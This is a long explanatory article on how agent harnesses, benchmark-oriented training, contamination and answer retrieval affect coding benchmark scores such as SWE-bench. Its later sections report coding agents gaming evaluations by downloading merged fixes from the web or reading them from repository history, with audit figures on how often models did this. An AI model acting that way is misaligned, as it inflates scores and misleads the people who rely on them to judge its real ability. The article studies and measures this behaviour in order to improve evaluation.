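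A statistically significant difference in a single run can also be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second run, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

### OpenCode's worst and best results

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the larger set, while Claude Code solved 78.2% and mini-swe-agent 79.3%. This gap of 8 to 9 points is larger than reruns typically produce, and Liu and Han found a likely cause.

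OpenCode limited each of the model's replies to 32,000 tokens. If the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the attempt ended. This happened in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed, nearly always without any change to the code. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the cutoff.

When Liu and Han excluded tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost its attempt to a fault, OpenCode's deficit shrank to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-swe-agent. The cut-off replies may therefore explain about half of the gap. In a direct test with a limit four times as high, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a suggestive but not conclusive result (p = 0.076).

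With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved more of the hard tasks than any other harness. It solved 27 in each run, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Luck has probably exaggerated this lead, because it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. But OpenCode's standing varied between models more than chance would easily explain. Nobody has identified the cause of its lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

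The harness had a clearer effect on cost, although this also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% between the most and least expensive harnesses. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-swe-agent. But shorter instructions don't always reduce total token use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-swe-agent, where it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

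Some of Liu and Han's choices probably made the harnesses look more alike than they are in everyday use. They gave all three the same limit on steps. They also installed OpenCode's search program in advance, because OpenCode normally downloads it on first use and the agents were offline. Without the program, OpenCode's score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks was 11 points lower, though 45 tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the difference. Fixing such problems makes the comparison of designs fairer, but an ordinary user might not notice them.

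### Why the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance

In an experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the effect of changing the harness seems to almost disappear. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks and calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation in results. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts.

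| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

This does not show that models matter nine times as much as harnesses. The model's share is the variance of the models' average scores divided by the variance of all individual results. If a fraction *p* of all attempts succeeds, the variance of the individual results is *p*(1 − *p*). Here the models average 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, and *p* is 93.9%, so the model's share is about 2.6%, close to the published figure.

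Most of that share comes from Inkling. Without it, the same calculation gives 0.06% for the model and 0.03% for the harness. If the experiment had instead included a fourth model that solved 40% of the tasks in every harness, the model would have explained about 35% of the variance and the harness 0.06%. The harnesses are the same in all three versions, so the shares describe only this particular choice of models, harnesses and tasks and don't measure how important harnesses are in general.

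The harness can also have a large effect on one model even when its overall share is small. Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode and failed nearly twice as often. It solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a split far too uneven to be chance. Dan and colleagues don't give a cause. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each varied by less than 2 points across the three harnesses, but both models failed so few tasks that a better harness could not have helped much.

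Liu and Han cite a similar comparison with more models, from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. Those ranges also depend on which models and harnesses were chosen, and most of the scores come from single runs.

### Twenty requests in a row

The studies so far gave agents one task at a time. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 requests, where each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one, and the final code must pass all the hidden tests. They ran their main experiment in mini-swe-agent, then tried four models in three other harnesses on 58 chains. The table shows how many chains each combination of model and harness completed.

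| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No alternative harness improved any model's score, and even GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. In five of the twelve comparisons, the alternative harness lowered the score by more than chance would easily explain.

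This doesn't show that mini-swe-agent is the best harness for long work. All three comparisons for a model use the same mini-swe-agent run, so if that run was lucky, all three alternatives look worse than they are. Cuadron and Gupta also couldn't enforce the same limit on tool time in the other harnesses. Their result is stronger evidence that a more elaborate harness wouldn't fix the agents' main problem, which was not noticing their own mistakes. In 139 of the 264 cases where a model failed a chain in both mini-swe-agent and another harness, it first failed at the same request.

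Chains of requests also magnify small differences in the failure rate per request. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 24 chains without an error in mini-swe-agent and 11 in Codex. If requests fail independently, a rise in the failure rate from about 4% to 8% per request is enough to produce that drop. The same rise would lower the score on a benchmark of single requests by about 4 points.

### When the harness matters

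Large score gaps between harnesses tend to have a specific cause. A weak adapter can ruin patches that would have worked, as with OpenClaw, and a small context window can end attempts early, as in Lewis's experiments. A model can also work poorly with a particular harness, which is harder to spot because other models may do well with the same harness.

The clearest case of poor fit comes from the reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues. They used nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. These are average scores over ten runs at the models' recommended temperatures:

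| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview perform equally well in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks in nano-agent. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. This case shows that a fixed harness can favour one model, although Vats and Golev write that comparing models is valid when the harness is fixed.

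Devstral-2 could apparently solve many more tasks in R2E-Gym than its score suggests. It averaged 35.4% at temperature zero, but with five attempts per task, it solved about 60% of tasks at least once. This gap would fit a model that often has trouble operating the harness, although Bjarnason and colleagues don't explain it.

Training may be one cause of poor fit between a model and a harness. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models given extra training in one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less.

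The harness that suits a model can also depend on the type of task, so a developer can't safely assume that a good match on one type will be a good match on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) includes 26 tasks that involve more than text. On these, Kimi K3 scored 60.9 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52.9 in Claude Code and 71.2 in Codex. The exact gaps are uncertain because there are only 26 tasks. On Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains, by contrast, Codex was the worst harness for GLM-5.3-Flash and made little difference to Kimi K3.

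When a capable model works in a mature harness without tight limits, even drastic changes to the harness may hardly affect the score. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three normal runs. Without the file-editing tools, it solved 36 and 37. It solved 34 without the command line, and 34 in a version of Claude Code a year older. A strong model can apparently work around a missing tool, for instance by editing files with shell commands.

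This makes it harder to attribute the 22-point spread on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard to ordinary differences between harnesses. Terminal tasks don't seem to produce such gaps by themselves. Vats and Golev found a gap of at most 8 points on similar tasks. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved 19 in mini-swe-agent and 20 in each of the other two harnesses. Neither study used Claude Opus 4.6 or harnesses tuned to the benchmark, so the effect could still be large under those conditions. To measure it, someone would have to run each of the leaderboard's harnesses several times, with the same effort setting and time limit, on tasks that no team had used for tuning.

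## Training a model toward the benchmark

A developer can also raise a score by changing the model itself, though this may or may not make the model better at programming. One study looked at seven open models whose SWE-bench Verified scores further training had raised by 13 to 33 points. On other coding tasks, the training lowered more of their scores than it raised.

Training can favour a benchmark in four ways, and each leaves something different in the model.

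| What the developer does | What it leaves in the model | Where the extra points should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on data that contains the solutions | Memories of particular fixes | New tasks |
| Trains on tasks with the same format and graders | Skill at that type of task | Tasks in a different format |
| Trains inside one harness | Habits that suit its tools and routines | Other harnesses |
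| Picks the version with the best benchmark score | Nothing new, but the chosen version may happen to suit these tasks | New tasks |

These often occur together. A model trained on thousands of bug fixes recorded in one harness practices fixing bugs and also learns how to work in that harness, and some of the fixes may be in the benchmark.

### What three models remembered

Contamination means that benchmark problems or solutions are in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because the fixes behind SWE-bench have been on GitHub for years and developers train their models on public code.

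In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found many faulty tests and also looked for contamination. One warning sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

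OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could try different prompts and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

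Given a task ID and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 produced the right file and method names and the two-line fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, along with the exact comment above them. The fix deleted those four lines, so Opus may have memorized Astropy's old code rather than the fix.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. GPT-5's prompt to Gemini contained only the ID `django__django-11099`, which does not describe the bug. Gemini answered that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and gave the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

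These examples prove exposure, but they don't show how many points it added. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks each model remembered, and a model may remember a short fix that it could have worked out anyway. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, they would account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. But some of those successes may have been guesses, and memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark may be right, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

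### Disguising a familiar codebase

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect in points. They disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects so that agents couldn't rely on familiar names. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looks. They left the hidden tests unchanged but reworded the issues, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

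| Model, in mini-swe-agent | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The last row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaks, so its 14.4-point drop is probably larger than it would be on the full benchmark. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

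Remembered answers account for only part of the drop. Someone who knows Django well finds bugs in it faster, and that is a real skill. The new names may also be misleading, since a ledger has little to do with a database query.

To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. All 110 were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. The equal scores don't firmly rule out added difficulty. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 disguised tasks, and a difference of four or five could easily be luck.

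The number of actions is more informative, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. Most of the extra work on the old tasks therefore probably came from losing familiar names. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions in the original codebase and 217 in the disguised one, and produced the same patch both times.

The researchers also revealed each issue to the models piece by piece, and human experts looked in the answers for details that weren't in the prompts. For every model, they found such details on more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with the project might infer.

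### Exercises that match the test

Developers usually try to remove benchmark problems from their training data by searching for matching text. This misses equivalent problems that are worded differently. One exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a function in a model's training data that does the same job with different names and a different method.

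Researchers searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the general text and all of the data from later training stages. Using an AI judge, they found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

It's debatable whether all of this is contamination. Flattening a list is such a common exercise that any large collection of Python code will include it.

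Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of data) using reworded versions of half the MBPP problems. The model's score rose by 2 points on that half and by 7 points on the other half. It hadn't practised the problems in the other half, so memory of specific answers can't explain the 7-point gain. The model had apparently become better at MBPP-style exercises, although scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve across the study.

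### Practice without leaked answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training on the test task can change how models rank even if no answer has leaked. They use the term for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the data. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but comparisons become unfair when some models have had much more of this training than others.

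They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted each model's accuracy *A* to the computation *C* used to train it:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

*r* is the score from guessing, *c*ₑ is the point where models start to beat guessing, *α* is the rate of improvement after that, and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal computation.

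That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

A second experiment makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which answer text a model gives the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options, as in MMLU, newer models did much better than older ones on the same questions. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats.

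Equal practice is a good correction when comparing how well developers trained their models. But most users want to know how well a model works as it comes, so its score without the extra practice is more relevant to them.

Some differences between models remain after the correction. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied versions of a mathematics model that developers had trained further to reason. Those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The lead almost disappeared after every model had practised on the benchmark's own questions, with the answer to only one of them. But models that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

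### Better on SWE-bench, worse on other Django tasks

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether training on SWE-bench-style tasks also improves other kinds of programming. They compared seven open models, which others had fine-tuned on transcripts of agents fixing GitHub issues, with the same models before that fine-tuning. Three of their four tests use code from Django, the source of 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The fourth is LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems.

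| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Django method from its description | 6 | 1 |
| Complete a half-written Django method | 1 | 6 |
| Find and repair a broken Django method | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

The model Skywork-SWE had gained 31 points on SWE-bench but lost 5.6 points on the repair test, even though that test looks the most similar to SWE-bench. The training had damaged two of the models more generally, and they sometimes failed to follow instructions. Many of the other score changes are only a few points, and each model had one attempt per task, so some of these changes are probably noise.

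Shibaev and colleagues saw a similar pattern in six models they fine-tuned. Each model improved at the one Django task it was trained on. On the other tests, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13.

This is good evidence against the claim that a higher SWE-bench score means better programming in general, at least for small models with narrow training. The models may still have become better at fixing bugs, since their training taught them to search a codebase over many steps, while these tests asked for a single reply without a harness. Leading developers train on a much wider range of tasks, so their models may behave differently.

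### Moving a model out of its training harness

The 29-point drop that Liu and Han cite comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. They ran four fine-tuned open models, and the two models those were tuned from, in four harnesses. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
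| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model, trained on transcripts from OpenHands, scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent. Some models in the table fell further. SWE-Lego fell by 44 points in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. Nex-N1 fell by 35 points in mini-swe-agent, although its training data came in several formats.

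Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these drops to fine-tuning because the original models vary less. But Qwen3-32B, which had none of this training, also fell from 29% with OpenHands to 8% with mini-swe-agent. Part of the drop therefore comes from mini-swe-agent being harder for these models to use.

The gain from training can depend on which agent software runs the model. Training added about 24 points to the Nebius model's score in OpenHands, 19 in Claude Code and 8 in OpenCode, but only 6 in mini-swe-agent, about a quarter of the OpenHands gain. SWE-Lego, however, gained more from training in mini-swe-agent (30 points) than in OpenHands (24 points). The OpenHands scores of the fine-tuned models come from published reports, so other differences in setup may also have affected these results.

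Models trained in a different harness still tend to improve most in the harness used for training. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 576 successful Claude Code transcripts that included explicit plans. Its score rose by 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They take this as a sign that planning skill transfers between harnesses, but a gain of 1.6 points on 500 tasks could be chance.

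Such training can make a model worse in a different harness. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks, in the mini-swe-agent harness. After fine-tuning, it solved 24.7% in mini-swe-agent but 35.0% in the harness its developers had built alongside it. In mini-swe-agent, 155 attempts ended without a patch, compared with 64 in the developers' harness.

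Training across many harnesses seems to help models cope with unfamiliar ones. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained this way coped better than models trained in a single harness, though Nex-N1's results show that a variety of harnesses isn't always enough.

Leading models depend much less on their developers' harnesses. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a simple harness, not tuned for particular tasks, that matched or beat the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases. However, the harness did adapt its tools to each family of models, so those models may still depend on familiar tool formats. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three general harnesses.

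### Picking the version with the best score

Developers train many versions of a model and choose one to release. If they choose by benchmark score, they favour the version that happens to suit that benchmark, even if no version was trained on it.

Picking the best of ten harness versions inflates a score in the same way, and the same formula gives the size of the effect. If ten versions of a model are equally good and any two get different results on 20% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the best score will be about 3.8 points above the average. Testing the winner on new problems removes this false gain. Rerunning it on the same 164 problems removes only part of the gain, because the winner may really be better at those problems but no better at others.

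The effect on the model is larger when developers use benchmark scores to choose training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. The final model then learns from data that favours those benchmarks, even if the data contains none of their questions. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) compare choosing versions by HumanEval score to p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result.

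### The PostTrainBench shortcut

A higher benchmark score can also reflect a real improvement in something other than what people think the benchmark measures. PostTrainBench, the ten-hour test of improving a small language model, is supposed to track progress toward AI systems that can do AI research and improve themselves. Agents get one high-end graphics processor and web access.

The blogger shash42 objects in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that agents can score well without doing much research. The easiest strategy is distillation, or training the small model on answers and reasoning that a stronger model has written. Such data is often free to download. According to shash42, the two leading systems at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, used distillation in most runs, and a large part of their success came from finding data from a recent strong model. A frontier developer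 can't get ahead this way because there is no stronger model to copy.

The objection is convincing as far as self-improvement goes, but it doesn't make the scores meaningless. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that distillation can give a small model lasting abilities, and finding good data and completing a training run in ten hours takes engineering skill. An evaluator who wants to measure research ability could ban data from stronger models or separately report the runs that use it.

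shash42 suggests that benchmark designers imagine training a model on similar tasks until it scores 90%, then ask what it still couldn't do. The JetBrains experiment by Shibaev and colleagues is a small version of that test for SWE-bench.

### New tasks and private tasks

A model can't have memorised the fix for a bug that nobody had fixed when its training ended. Refreshed benchmarks such as SWE-rebench therefore draw on recent issues. Tasks created after the model's release are the safest choice, because developers don't always state clearly when their training data ends.

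GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% on the March 2026 SWE-rebench tasks and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. Contamination may not explain the whole 29-point gap, because the new tasks may be harder. The lower score also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, because it comes from only 110 tasks.

Comparing several models helps to show whether scores fell because the new tasks are harder or because a model had an advantage on the old ones. Suppose one model drops by 25 points on new tasks and another of similar strength drops by 10. Harder tasks could explain a 10-point drop in both, but the first model's further 15-point drop suggests that it had an advantage on the old tasks.

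Newly written problems work in a similar way. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere had people with programming contest experience write 161 Python problems, called LBPP. Every model did worse on them than on HumanEval, as expected, since the writers kept only problems that a strong model had failed. But the ranking also changed. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, although luck can easily move a model a place or two on so few problems.

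A more direct test changes only the training data. When Matton and colleagues added a popular set of AI-written exercises to one Cohere model's training data, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9 points, but its LBPP score didn't change. Many of those exercises closely resemble HumanEval problems.

SWE-rebench uses new tasks but has the same format as SWE-bench, so a model that has practised fixing thousands of GitHub issues keeps that advantage on it. Evaluators need a different kind of task to detect the effect of this practice, and a different harness to detect habits the model learned from the harness it was trained with.

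Private tasks can stay unseen longer than public ones, but not necessarily forever. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the tasks to the company's servers, and Matton and colleagues warn that such requests can end up in later training data. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes. OpenAI still favours privately written tasks for future benchmarks, but for now it recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The same questioning by GPT-5 found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

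Developers can also check their data before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark problems, including problems from three versions of Terminal-Bench, to look for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Checking for the same meaning could catch reworded problems that ordinary filters miss, but outsiders can repeat this check only if the developer publishes the training data.

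## Finding the published answer during the test

Answer retrieval means finding the published solution during the test instead of working it out. It differs from contamination, in which the solution was in the model's training data. New tasks don't fully prevent it, because an agent with web access can find a fix that developers published after the model's training ended.

The coding company Cursor judged in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. But when Cursor blocked the main ways to find the answers, the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could evidently solve many of those tasks without looking up the fix.

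### Why agents can find the answers

Tasks in the SWE-bench format are bugs that someone has already fixed, so the answer to a public task is usually online. An agent working on the `kernS` bug could open a newer version of SymPy on GitHub and copy the corrected function. Fixes also appear in later package releases and on pages that host the benchmark's data.

An agent may also find the fix without the web, in the project's own history. Most projects use Git, a program that records every change to the code. Benchmark builders copy a project and return its files to their state before the fix, but the copy's history can still contain the fix and later changes. The first version of SWE-Bench Pro had this flaw, as did the original SWE-bench containers until the maintainers removed the later history.

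Agents can find the published answer through ordinary debugging. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug report, something that used to work had broken, so the agent searched the project's history for the original fix, as a developer might. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent couldn't reproduce a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq because the container had a newer version installed. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

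Even a harmless-looking tool such as internet access can change what a score measures. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a program from its finished version, without the source code. When given open internet access in trials, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes identified the project the program came from and downloaded the source code. A pass then showed that the model could identify the project, but not that it could rebuild the program.

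### Cursor's audit

In late 2025 this behaviour still seemed rare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of five models on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents had internet access to install packages. It found that OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 tasks by reading a newer version of the code, and found no such cases for the other four models, though it may have missed some.

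Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor got very different results with a newer model. (Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.) An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw each problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

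Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, standard → strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
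| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

Cursor sells a coding product and has its own private benchmark, CursorBench, so it has a commercial reason to point out flaws in public ones. But it also reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which it probably wouldn't have published if it only wanted to promote its product.

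The stricter harness also changes how the models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind.

Other evaluators may see smaller gaps. Cursor's old containers still had the later history, and Jain notes that agents looked for the published answer more often when told to work without stopping. The strict harness also blocks legitimate uses of the web, which may explain some of the drop.

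### Copying a fix the model could have written

A model that retrieves an answer might have been able to solve the task without it. An agent may copy a fix because it found one before trying to write its own.

While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues saw a frontier model copy reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, which is equivalent to about 16 points on the original 731-task benchmark. Counting all 351 copied solutions as failures would have lowered the score by 48 points.

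The 16-point figure is an estimate. Some of the 114 failures may have been bad luck, because results vary between identical runs. Some of the 237 successes may have relied on other websites or on remembered code.

Cursor's figures fit the same pattern. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 of its successes, but solved only about 103 fewer tasks in the strict harness. Even if it had retrieved the fix in every task it lost, it could still solve about three quarters of those 400 tasks without the usual ways of finding the fix.

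Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues tested this more directly in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026). They removed the later history from the containers, then ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without network access, three times per task. They also tested leaving the network on but telling the agents to build their own solutions from the files provided. Three AI judges read the records and voted on whether an agent had used a shortcut, such as downloading the fix or rewriting it from memory.

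| Model | Runs solved with a shortcut, network on | Score, network on | Score, network off | Score, network on, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.7% | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.9% | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 72.1% | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used a shortcut and solved the task in 72% of all runs, but its score fell by only about 13 points when the network was off. The instruction to work independently lowered scores as much, or nearly as much, as turning off the network.

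With the network off and no such instruction, the judges still counted 15% to 26% of runs as solved with a shortcut, probably mostly remembered code. Adding the instruction cut that share to less than 7%, but the offline scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Either the models hadn't needed the remembered code, or they kept using it without saying so.

The share of attempts in which an agent saw the fix therefore doesn't reliably show how many points it gained. For Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, estimates of the gain differ. VentureBeat reports that the data company Datacurve flagged more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for reading the fix in the repository's history. Cursor's strict harness lowered the model's score by less than a point, but in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing the later history lowered it from 57.5% to 50.6%. In that study, the agent opened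 the recorded fix on only 4.7% of tasks, so part of the 6.9-point drop probably came from chance or from other clues in the history.

### Why some models look up more answers

Models differ greatly in how often they look for the fix. In the early runs that Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search and may have done so on different kinds of tasks, so this 25-point gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

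Cursor's results show that Claude models don't always behave this way. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for clear evidence that agents had deliberately exploited the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, most often by reading the reference solution in the history. Among the tasks they compared, the share of passes with such evidence rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the history and the network varied between tests, so the models alone may not explain these changes.

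GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited the test on 71 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than Sol. Astra could apparently solve most of those 71 tasks without exploiting the test, though it is also a newer model. The comparison between Anthropic's models is less reassuring, because Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited the test on 12 of those 13.

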